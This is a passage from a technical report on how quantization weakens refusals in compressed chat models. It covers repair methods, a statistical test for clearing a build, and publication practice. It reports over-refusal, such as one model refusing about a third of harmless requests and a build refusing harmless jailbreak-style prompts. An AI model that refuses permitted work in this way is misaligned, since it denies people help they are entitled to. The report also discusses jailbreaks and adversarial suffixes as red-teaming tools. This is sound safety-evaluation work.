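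Part of the gain may come from choosing settings by their scores on the test itself. The SafetyBench score was 58.1% with α at 0.5 and 59.0% with α at 1.0. CAQ's lead over OSTQuant was much smaller on the other two models in the main comparison, at 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B.

SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether a build still refuses. Wee and colleagues ran one free-text test, on Qwen2-7B with harmful requests from AdvBench. They report that the CAQ build resisted these requests best, but they plot the results without stating the rates. The calibration text was 128 samples of Wikipedia articles, so any protection for refusals would have to come indirectly, from preserving other effects of chat training.

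### Q-realign: repairing fine-tuning damage while quantizing

Developers who fine-tune a model for an app may weaken its refusals before they quantize it. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to restore them. Their method starts from the aligned chat model, before the developer's fine-tuning:

1. For each layer, train a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the same classifiers work for any later fine-tune of that model.
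2. Quantize the fine-tuned model with OmniQuant, a quantizer that learns its scaling factors and clipping limits from calibration data. Use 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones.
3. For harmless prompts, keep each layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model. For harmful prompts, push the activations further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

The penalty for a harmful prompt is log(1 + e^−s), where *s* is the classifier's score, positive on the harmful side. A harmful prompt that the fine-tuned model places on the harmless side, at −1, has a penalty of 1.31. Moving it to +2 cuts the penalty to 0.13. This is meant to restore refusal by making the model's internal representations of harmful prompts clearly different from those of harmless ones.

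Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. They then used a classifier to judge free-text replies to AdvBench requests.

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after Q-realign (W8A8) | Accuracy on MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 48.4%, 47.6% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 7.9% | 48.0%, 47.2% |
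| 20% | 51.0% | 11.0% | 47.9%, 47.3% |

The method also cut ASR from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, both fine-tuned with 10% harmful examples. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

Results depended on the bit width. For the Llama model fine-tuned with 10% harmful examples, ASR fell from 44.2% to 8.7% at W8A8, but only to 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The second setting is closer to most 4-bit files for laptops, and it also lowered MMLU accuracy by about three points. At W4A4, ASR fell to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing, and the replies became less coherent.

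Much of the protection came from the harmful prompts in the calibration data. When Tan and colleagues reduced the share of these prompts from 75% to 50%, the attack success rate at W8A8 rose to 15.8%. When they used only harmful prompts, the model stopped producing coherent text.

Q-realign is the most practical of these repairs for a model already damaged by fine-tuning. Its developers did not test whether it restores refusals lost to rounding or whether it causes over-refusal. The design could cause over-refusal because a harmless request with alarming words may already lie near the classifier's boundary, and 50 harmless examples may not be enough to keep the model answering it.

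### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

Another approach is to find the weights that matter most for safety and leave them unrounded. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores each weight by

safety score = sensitivity on AdvBench − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

where sensitivity is the average squared gradient. Subtracting the second term favours weights that matter for safety in particular over those that matter for everything. The researchers add a similar score for social bias, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

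| Test | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, ASR | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| HEx-PHI, ASR | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| MultiJail in English, safe replies | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| MultiJail in Korean, safe replies | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| MultiJail in Arabic, safe replies | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The two largest improvements are hard to explain as protection. The original model gave only 15.2% safe replies in Korean, and keeping original weights should bring a build closer to that figure, yet the protected build gave 66.1%. Either the rounding errors in the other 40% of weights happened to make the model much safer, or something else differed between the runs. On Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, AWQ hadn't made the model less safe, so those tests can't show a repair.

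It is also unclear whether it matters which weights are protected. When the researchers used Q-resafe's scoring instead of their own, ASR was lower on Do-Not-Answer but higher on HEx-PHI. Protecting a random 60% of the weights would have been a useful control.

The bigger problem is size. Keeping 60% of weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 averages 11.2 bits per weight, more than in an ordinary 8-bit file. Protecting 40% averages 8.8 bits and protecting 20% averages 6.4, before counting the space needed to record which weights are kept at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues' version of Q-resafe for AWQ skips the training and keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. This brought Llama-2's ASR under altered sampling back to within about a point of the original model's, but at the default 60% it would also average 11.2 bits per weight.

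### Adding refusals to the calibration or training data

Adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration text would be the easiest change for anyone who already uses a calibrated quantizer. The closest direct comparison is of pruning, not quantization. Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights from two Llama models. They chose which weights to remove using either ordinary instructions or AdvBench requests that Llama-2 had refused. They then tested the models on 100 other AdvBench requests, with and without adversarial suffixes (strings of text that help to jailbreak a model).

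| Model | Calibration data | ASR, direct requests | ASR, adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None (original) | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original) | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 1% | 4% |

Refusal data helped most against the suffixes, but it lowered Llama-2's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions to 36.0%, compared with 40.5% with ordinary instructions. Pruning does more damage than 4-bit rounding and uses the data differently, so quantized models may benefit less from refusal data. The calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the measured benefit is probably too high.

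Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair refusal directly by strengthening the refusal direction in one layer's weights. This reduced most attack success rates in the pruned models by a relative 10% to 40%. They did not try it on quantized models, where the direction had barely changed.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) protects refusals only if the training data reinforces refusal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on harmless conversations was not enough to protect them. Q-resafe is close to a safety-aware form of QAT because it rounds each update during training. For models fine-tuned with QLoRA, *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) explores a different repair, projecting the small set of added weights back towards directions associated with safety.

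### Why more bits work better than finer groups

Using 8 bits for every weight requires no harmful prompts, training or special software. Kaya found no significant shift in refusal at 8 bits in any of three models, but refusal still shifted in 4-bit builds with smaller groups or some 6-bit layers, even though both of those settings reduce the average error.

This may happen because errors in different parts of a model can cancel. For example, if 4-bit rounding in the attention layers raises the margin in favour of refusing by 0.2 and rounding elsewhere lowers it by 0.3, the net change is −0.1. Keeping only the attention layers at 6 bits makes their errors about four times smaller, so they raise the margin by only about 0.05 and the net change becomes about −0.25. The model is larger and more accurate on average, but it refuses less than it would with 4 bits throughout. Using 8 bits throughout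 shrinks both errors about 18-fold, so the margin changes by less than 0.01.

Quantizing weights in smaller groups has a similar weakness. It changes the step size for each group, which makes the errors smaller but also changes their pattern, and the new pattern may make the model more likely to comply with requests it should refuse.

Keeping weights at 8 bits takes more memory. At the bits per weight that llama.cpp measured for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 3 billion parameters would take up about 3.2 GB in Q8_0 and 1.8 GB in Q4_K_M. An app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can use only about 2 GB, so only the Q4_K_M version would fit. Eight-bit weights also don't remove errors caused by rounding the activations or the attention cache, and the cache needs a separate fix.

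### Which remedies fit a standard edge file?

| Remedy | Compatibility with ordinary edge formats |
|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | Yes, in all the main runtimes |
| Refusals in calibration data | Yes, where the quantizer accepts custom text, as llama.cpp does for its importance matrix |
| Q-resafe with training | In principle, if the runtime reads the format used in training; converting to another format rounds the weights again |
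| Scattered 16-bit weights | No; a Q4_K block, for example, stores all 256 of its weights at 4 bits |
| CAQ | The rotations and scales merge into the weights, but few edge runtimes support 4-bit activations |
| Q-realign | Plausible at W8A8, if the converter accepts the learned scales and clipping limits |

Q-resafe, CAQ and Q-realign report results from GPUs, not from exported GGUF or LiteRT files. This is a particular concern for Q-resafe, because converting a repaired bitsandbytes build to Q4_K_M introduces new rounding errors after the repair.

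If fine-tuning caused the loss of refusals, it makes more sense to repair the 16-bit model by adding refusals to its training data and then convert it as usual. The repaired model can be converted to any format, though conversion may still weaken some of the restored refusals.

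## How should a validation gate test refusal, and what else must it test?

A validation gate should run the same prompts through the quantized build and the original model, and pass the build only if the results rule out a rise in harmful replies above a small preset limit. Over-refusal needs its own limit, because a build that refused everything would otherwise pass. Even a good refusal test misses other faults, such as stereotypes in answers to harmless questions, so the gate should test for those too.

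A workable gate has five steps:

1. Fix the exact file, runtime, chat template and sampling settings, and choose the limits.
2. Run the same prompts through the original and the build.
3. Label every reply without telling the judge which model wrote it.
4. Calculate the shift in each rate and its uncertainty.
5. Pass the build, fail it or collect more data.

Kadadekar's index of refusal wording can't replace these steps, since calculating it takes the same replies.

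### Fix the build and its settings

The gate should test the exact file that users will receive, because rebuilding a file can change its behaviour. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared GPTQ and AWQ builds made with different random samples of the same calibration text. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method was more accurate.

A quantized model's accuracy can also depend on the runtime. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM and saw accuracy fall from 57.2% to 17.7%. The drop was much smaller in Transformers, so they suspected a bug in vLLM. A developer who tests in one runtime and ships in another could miss a fault like this.

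Both models should receive the same tokens, including the app's system prompt. Kaya sent prompts to llama.cpp as token IDs and kept the date that Llama's template inserts the same in every run. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) argues that safety tests should also cover batching, or processing several requests together. If the app handles one request at a time, the gate should as well.

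The 16-bit original may be too large to run on the phone. A developer can run it on a workstation instead, but comparing it with the quantized build on the phone will then also include differences in hardware and software. Those differences should count towards the result because users experience them too. Running the quantized build on the workstation as well would help show whether a failure came from quantization or from the phone's hardware or software.

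### Compare the replies prompt by prompt

A changed label on one prompt doesn't prove that quantization caused the change, because labels also change without it. Kübler and colleagues ran the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 test questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. With a different program, type of GPU or number of GPUs, 2.4% to 2.8% of answers changed. None of these changes significantly lowered accuracy. A gate should include a control, such as a second run of the original model or an 8-bit build. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit builds changed up to 10% of labels without a significant shift.

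The useful question is whether the labels changed more often in one direction. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only the build's reply was harmful, and *c* the number on which only the original's was. McNemar's test uses just these two counts:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test takes the difference between the number of labels that changed towards harm and the number that changed away from it, squares it, and divides by the total number of changes. If quantization were equally likely to change a label in either direction, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose labels changed on 100 of 557 prompts. If 64 changed towards harm and 36 away from it, the result is 28²/100, or 7.84, which is good evidence of a shift. If the split was 54 to 46, the result is 0.64, well below the threshold. Churn, the share of labels that changed, is 18% in both cases. *RefusalBench*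 (2026) uses the same test to compare refusals across versions of a model.

When few labels change, an exact version of the test treats each change as a fair coin toss. *SafeStart* (2026) used it on a mixture-of-experts model that normally sent each token through eight of its sub-networks. With only four active, harmful replies rose from 6 to 12 out of 472, because eight labels changed to harmful and two changed back. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time, so the doubling was weak evidence of a real increase.

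### How many prompts does the test need?

The number of prompts depends on the churn and on the smallest shift that the developer wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (churn − shift²) / shift²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The term in the second bracket is the variance that Kübler and colleagues derive for a paired difference. With 18% churn, detecting a 5-point shift takes

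7.84 × (0.18 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 557 prompts

With 8% churn, it takes about 243 prompts. Kaya's default 4-bit builds had churn between those two rates or just above, so both rates are reasonable planning values for small models. A developer who gave each model a different set of prompts would need about 1,018 in each set to detect a rise from 18% to 23%.

A test that is too small will miss most losses. With 18% churn and 50 prompts, the chance of detecting a 5-point shift is about 13%. If "no significant difference" were enough to pass, a developer could get a degraded build through by testing it on too few prompts.

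### Make the build prove that it is close enough

An *equivalence margin* avoids this problem. Before the test, the developer states the largest acceptable rise in harmful replies, and the build passes only if the data rule out a larger one. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

The check uses a 90% interval for the shift:

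shift ± 1.645 × √((churn − shift²) / n)

A three-way rule can then settle the result:

- **Pass** if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.
- **Fail** if the upper end reaches the margin and the whole interval is above zero.
- **Collect more data** otherwise.

The table applies the rule to some of Kaya's results, with Kaya's margin of 5 points and no correction for the number of tests.

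| Build | Test | Shift | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | Complying with jailbreaks | +1.0 | −2.3 to +4.3 | Pass |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q4_K_M | Complying with jailbreaks | +2.5 | −0.3 to +5.3 | Collect more data |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | Harmful replies, fixed opening | +6.2 | +3.3 to +9.1 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | Harmful replies, plain requests | +2.7 | +1.4 to +3.9 | Pass |
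| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | Complying with jailbreaks | −10.3 | −13.5 to −7.0 | Pass |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | Refusing harmless jailbreak-style requests | +5.7 | +2.1 to +9.3 | Fail |

The Q4_K_M build showed no significant shift, but 400 prompts were too few to rule out a 5-point rise. A 5-point margin can also be far too wide. Qwen2.5-3B passed on plain requests even though its harmful replies nearly tripled, from 9 to 24 out of 562. A 2-point margin, which that Qwen build would have failed, makes more sense where the original model almost always refuses.

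Singh gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to show equivalence when the true shift is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × churn / margin²

With a 5-point margin, the formula gives about 445 prompts at 18% churn and 198 at 8%. The chance of passing a margin that applies in both directions is then about 60%, not the 80% Singh states, because the result can miss the margin on either side. The 80% figure is correct for a limit on harmful replies alone. A build that is slightly worse than its original needs many more prompts. If it is truly 2 points worse, only 3 points separate it from the margin, and the test needs about 1,230 prompts at 18% churn.

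Some results will remain undecided even with a sensible plan. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used a similar three-way rule to check whether ending an evaluation early changed its scores, and three of nine comparisons were undecided with up to 200 matched items. The developer should decide in advance how many times to add prompts and what to do if the result is still undecided when the budget runs out. If undecided builds ship by default, a build can ship without being shown to fall within the margin.

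Each extra look at the data also increases the chance of a lucky result. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned looks, for example 2.5% for each of two looks.

### Testing many builds

A developer who tests six harmless builds at the 5% level has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results are independent. Holm's correction, which Kaya used, limits that chance to 5%. It compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. These stricter thresholds make the test less sensitive. At the strictest threshold, detecting a 5-point shift with 18% churn takes about 860 prompts instead of 557.

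For a safety gate, passing a bad build is the more dangerous error. Suppose a developer makes ten builds whose true shift is exactly at the margin, and ships whichever one passes. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so at least one will pass about 40% of the time. Correcting only for false alarms makes the gate more lenient and does not address the risk of a lucky pass. The developer should also make the passing standard stricter, or retest the chosen build on fresh prompts.

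Testing several categories of request raises the same problem within one build. Kübler and colleagues propose a *pooled* test, which adds up the changed labels from all categories, and a *max drop* test, which takes the category with the largest drop and simulates how large that drop would be by chance. The pooled test is better at detecting a small loss across all categories, while the max drop test is better at detecting a loss concentrated in one, as when a build stops refusing requests about weapons but otherwise behaves normally. Using both would suit a refusal gate, with a correction for running two tests.

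### Which prompts should the gate use?

| Prompts | What they can reveal | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | A collapse of refusal | StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench |
| Jailbreaks | Smaller losses, where the original is less certain | WildJailbreak's harmful prompts |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | Refusal triggered by vocabulary | XSTest's 250 safe prompts |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak style | Refusal triggered by style | WildJailbreak's 210 harmless prompts |

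Developers should analyse these sets separately. A single score, such as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, would not change if both rates rose by 10 points. Kaya's default Llama build would have passed a test of jailbreaks alone, and only the harmless requests written in the same style revealed that it refused too much. Labels changed on 22 of those 210 harmless prompts. At that rate of change, ruling out a 5-point rise in over-refusal takes about 260 prompts, so a developer would need to write or find about 50 more.

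The test prompts should not come from the data used to calibrate or repair the build. Some should be specific to the app, since a general benchmark may contain few of the requests that, for example, a children's homework helper should decline. If the app lets users edit the start of a reply, the gate should also test replies that begin with fixed text.

A developer can shorten the test by choosing prompts whose results are likely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. Removing these almost halved the test but kept about 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights. The same method would work for jailbreaks, provided that the developer rescales the margin, because a 5-point shift on the full set could become about 9 points on the reduced one. The method is a poor choice for plain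 requests, because dropping those that the original model always refuses would remove the prompts that reveal a collapse in refusal.

### Judge errors can hide a shift or create one

Every judge mislabels some replies. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful replies that it catches, and *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it correctly labels harmless. The measured rate is then

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

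If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the measured shift equals the true shift multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report a real 5-point rise as 3.75 points. Without a correction, a build could stay within the margin because the judge understated the shift.

Errors that differ between the models are worse, because they can produce a measured shift when behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose that 80% of replies from both models are harmless, but the build's are more repetitive, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 5%. The measured rate of harm would rise by 4 points with no real change. *SafeStart* reports that with two sub-networks active instead of eight, harmful replies rose by 30.3 points according to Llama Guard 3 but only 1.5 points according to HarmBench's classifier. Of the 147 replies that Llama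 Guard newly flagged, 67 were degenerate text. A gate should therefore count incoherent replies separately and set a limit on them as well.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels. Dedicated classifiers flagged too many replies as harmful, while general language models used as judges missed harmful ones. When the judge is a classifier, the paper suggests multiplying the measured ASR by the classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the same correction.

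Multiplying by precision corrects for false alarms but not for missed harm. Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are, so a figure measured on the original model may be wrong for the quantized build. For the judge in the example above, precision is about 25% if 2% of replies are harmful and about 80% if 20% are.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that accounts for both kinds of error:

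true rate ≈ (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A developer estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the replies. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels gave an interval just under 10 points wide, which is too imprecise to settle a 5-point margin. It is a better use of time to label the pairs on which the judge's two labels differ, plus a sample of the pairs on which they match, as Kaya did. Kaya's sample of matching pairs was small and left a wide interval, so a larger sample is worth labelling.

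A refusal sentence placed before the content can mislead people as well as models. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a careful annotator twice mislabelled a reply for this reason. The labelling instructions should tell both people and models to read to the end and judge the content.

### Let replies finish, and ask more than once

A short limit on reply length makes labels less reliable. In Kaya's tests, the judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies cut off at the limit, compared with 12.9% of those that ended naturally. The gate should use the app's own limit and record how many of each model's replies reach it. If quantization makes replies longer, a short limit could cut off more harmful content from the quantized build than from the original model, making the build look safer than it is.

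The sampling settings should also match the app's. Prasad and Pal found that a higher temperature can make refusals much less stable even when the average ASR barely changes, so a greedy test is not enough for an app that samples. According to *The Instability of Safety*, a single reply gives the wrong label for 7.6% of prompts, and ten or more replies per prompt make the label 98% reliable.

Those figures apply to the labels of individual prompts. One reply per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average shift, but a noisier one, and using more prompts can compensate. With several replies per prompt, a developer should average the labels for each prompt before comparing the models. Replies to the same prompt are not independent, so counting ten of them as ten separate tests would make the interval too narrow.

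Repeated sampling also allows a stricter measure, the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. This measure is closer to what a persistent user could achieve, but it magnifies judge error. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of ten harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that evaluations became more reliable when they collected several flagged replies per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

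### A model can refuse well and still volunteer stereotypes

In *QuantiBias*, published in July 2026, Ferrara tested builds of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per weight down to a measured 1.13. Ferrara used StrongREJECT and XSTest to test refusal and over-refusal. The questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, described people in situations but didn't give enough information to answer, so the right choice was "unknown". The main test used 320 open-ended requests in eight languages, each of which the model could answer with or without volunteering a stereotype. The 1.13-bit build wrote in one Japanese reply that a careless appearance implies a lack of interest in work.

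Two models judged the open-ended answers: Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same family as the model under test, and Claude Sonnet-5, which is from a different developer.

| Measured bits per weight | 16 | 5.24 | 2.79 | 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| BBQ, correct "unknown" answers | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
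| MMLU-Redux, exam questions | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Stereotyped answers, Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, Claude Sonnet-5 | Not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Claude labelled about a quarter of the open-ended answers as containing a stereotype, although refusal and multiple-choice bias scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that those scores can't replace a test of open-ended answers. Ferrara reports no open-ended result for the 16-bit original, which might have produced just as many stereotypes, so the finding isn't evidence that quantization caused them.

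The share nearly doubled as compression went from 5.24 to 1.13 bits when Qwen3-8B was the judge, but stayed roughly flat when Claude was. In a smaller comparison, Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched on 85% of answers, while Qwen3-8B's labels were uncorrelated with either. An independent judge scored the severity of the 48 answers that Qwen3-8B had flagged at 1.13 bits and found no biased content in ten of them. The rise in Qwen3-8B's figures is therefore weak evidence that the share increases with compression, and Ferrara treats it as provisional.

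A separate benchmark, CEB, which measures how often a model continues a text in a biased way, gives better evidence of a rise. Each build received about 960 prompts. Between the 5.24-bit and 2.79-bit builds of Qwen3.6-27B, biased continuations rose from 3.5% to 21.9% by Qwen3-8B's labels and from 13.5% to 23.0% by Claude's. In a screen of five other model families, however, Claude labelled only 60 answers per build, and the changes between 8-bit and 2-bit builds were too small to distinguish from chance.

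The steady refusal rate at 1.13 bits may reflect training as well as rounding, because Ferrara describes the lowest-bit builds as "end-to-end" low-bit models and compares them with models designed for very few bits. Ordinary quantization to between one and two bits made Llama 3 8B almost useless in llama.cpp's measurements, so a developer shouldn't expect refusal to survive it.

Reasoning before answering roughly halved the stereotype rate in Qwen3.6-27B but made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B. These labels also came from Qwen3-8B, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A gate should test the model with reasoning on or off, whichever the app uses.

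### New biased answers in smaller models

Multiple-choice bias tests can still be useful for models closer to phone size. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to about 7 billion parameters, each at five levels of precision, on 12,148 BBQ questions whose right answer was always "unknown". They asked each question five times at a temperature of 0.3. Among the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype, they counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer at each level of precision.

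| Model | New biased answers, 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Perplexity was a poor guide to the damage. At 3 bits, perplexity rose much less in Mistral than in Qwen, but the share of questions with new biased answers was three times as high in Mistral.

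This method counts only changes for the worse, and sampling alone would produce some of them. A question with a 5% chance of a stereotyped answer on each attempt has a 77% chance of producing none in five attempts, then a 23% chance of producing at least one in the next five. Rath and Maliakkal didn't rerun the originals to measure this effect. Their 8-bit results are a rough substitute, and because those stayed below 1%, chance probably explains only a small part of the changes at 4 and 3 bits.

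The totals also worsened. Across the three models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Some of this could be guessing, since a model that picked at random would choose the stereotype a third of the time. But Mistral chose it more than a third of the time at 3 bits, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

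Scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test, did not change in Ferrara's much larger 27-billion-parameter model, which answered almost every question correctly before quantization. A developer should therefore not drop BBQ because of that result, nor rely on it alone.

### Other languages and runaway replies

An English refusal test may miss larger losses in other languages. Ferrara cites *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* for the finding that quantization does the most damage in languages other than English. In *QuantiBias*, according to Claude's labels, stereotypes became more common at lower precision in Russian, Japanese and Chinese, but not in English or German. The original prompts differed between languages, so the stereotype rates are not comparable across languages, but each language's trend is based on the same prompts at every precision.

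The gate needs an absolute minimum rate of safe replies for each language the app supports, as well as a limit on change, because the original model may already be weak. If the original gave only 15% safe replies in some language, a build that gave 12% could stay within a 5-point margin. An original that falls below the minimum needs repair before anyone quantizes it. Absolute limits would help in English too. Qwen3.6-27B refused about a third of XSTest's harmless requests at every precision, so a test of the change in over-refusal would not detect this problem.

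Some faults appear only when the model can reply at length to harmless prompts. Kaya gave 200 ordinary prompts to an MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B, with up to 512 tokens per reply. In 10.5% of replies, the model failed to stop and invented the user's next message. None of the other builds tested did this. The same build showed no significant shift in harmful replies with a fixed opening, so a gate based on that test alone could have passed it. Checking a few hundred full-length replies to ordinary prompts for invented turns would catch the fault. A program can do this by searching for the template's turn markers, so the check needs no judge.

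## Should a refusal test be required before an edge model ships?

Developers should test refusal before they ship a compressed chat model, and publishing the result should become normal practice. The case for legally requiring the test for every build is weaker, because researchers have no standard test and anyone can make a build. A duty to name the exact build behind a published safety result would be easier to justify. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 expressly requires a refusal test after quantization, and typical phone models fall well below the thresholds for the strictest duties in either law.

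Recommending a test, making it a norm and requiring it by law need different amounts of justification. Testing is prudent for a developer if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. A norm should also help other people, such as app makers who download a build and can't tell how it was tested. A law has to define who must test, which builds count and what result passes, and it imposes costs even on developers whose builds were already fine.

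### How much would a test cost?

The computing for a refusal test is cheap, judging by *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. Kadadekar generated 48,603 replies from 51 builds in about 35 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,390 an hour. A local judge model produced 21,096 labels in about 15 GPU-hours. The smaller models ran on a laptop and the larger ones on a rented GPU at $0.77 an hour.

Suppose a gate has 500 plain harmful requests, 500 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless requests, and gives all of them to both the original and the build. At Kadadekar's speeds and prices, the 4,000 replies would cost about this much:

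| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 4,000 replies | 2.9 | $2 |
| Label them with a local judge | 2.8 | $2 |
| Label them again with Claude Sonnet 4 | None | $9 |
| Have people label 400 pairs | None | $400 |

The labour cost assumes two minutes per pair at $30 an hour. The generation cost could be several times higher, because about half of Kadadekar's prompts were exam questions, which probably drew shorter answers. Collecting ten replies per prompt would raise generation and local judging to about 57 GPU-hours, or $44. Time is a bigger constraint than money when testing on a phone, since one phone generating ten tokens a second would need about 14 hours to produce 2,000 replies of 256 tokens each.

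A company with a chat app can easily afford this, although the staff time to set up the first test would add to the bill. It would be harder to afford for someone who uploads 20 builds of a model for free. The GPU time would still cost only about $46, since the original needs to run only once, but labelling 400 pairs for every build would cost $8,000. It would make sense to use automated judges for all 20 and save the human labels for builds close to the limit.

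Some apps don't need the test. A loss of refusal would matter little in an app that uses a language model only to sort receipts and never shows users the model's text.

### What do makers publish about their compressed models?

Google's technical report and announcement for Gemma 4 give no separate safety results for the compressed versions. Yet phone users get compressed models. *On-Device Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes Gemini Nano, for example, as quantized to 4 bits for deployment. Google may test these builds privately, but an app maker can't rely on unpublished results.

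Meta released quantized versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B for phones. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it made one set with quantization-aware training and the other with SpinQuant, a post-training method. An app maker can therefore choose between two official compressed versions of the same model, and a refusal test result for one would not show how the other behaves.

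Meta assessed safety after compressing Llama Guard, a classifier that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) concludes that the pruned and quantized model improves on its predecessors in safety and efficiency. This shows that a large developer can evaluate the compressed version of a model and publish the result. But Llama Guard's only task is to detect unsafe text, so any ordinary accuracy test of it is also a safety test, whereas a chat model can keep its accuracy and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

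Apple (2025) describes an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that uses 2-bit quantization-aware training. A safety test of this model covers what users receive only if Apple runs it with the 2-bit weights, because this kind of training normally also keeps a more precise copy. Outsiders disagree about the format, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes it as "aggressive low-bit palettization" (storing weights as references to a small table of values) rather than a uniform 2-bit scheme.

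Alibaba's guide to making GGUF files of its Qwen models recommends checking perplexity but includes no refusal test. Most of the public evidence on refusal in compressed Qwen models comes from independent researchers, as does much of the evidence on Llama and Microsoft's Phi models.

Hosted models have a similar documentation problem. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It looked for a named version that the provider had evaluated, an identifier showing users which version they were getting, and an account of which changes trigger a new evaluation. None of the 13 companies provided all three.

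The problem should be easier to solve for edge models, because a downloaded file doesn't change unless someone replaces it. A developer could publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, next to the safety results. Anyone could then confirm that they had the tested file, though they would still need to match the runtime, template and sampling settings used in the test.

### Does a safety result apply only to the build that was tested?

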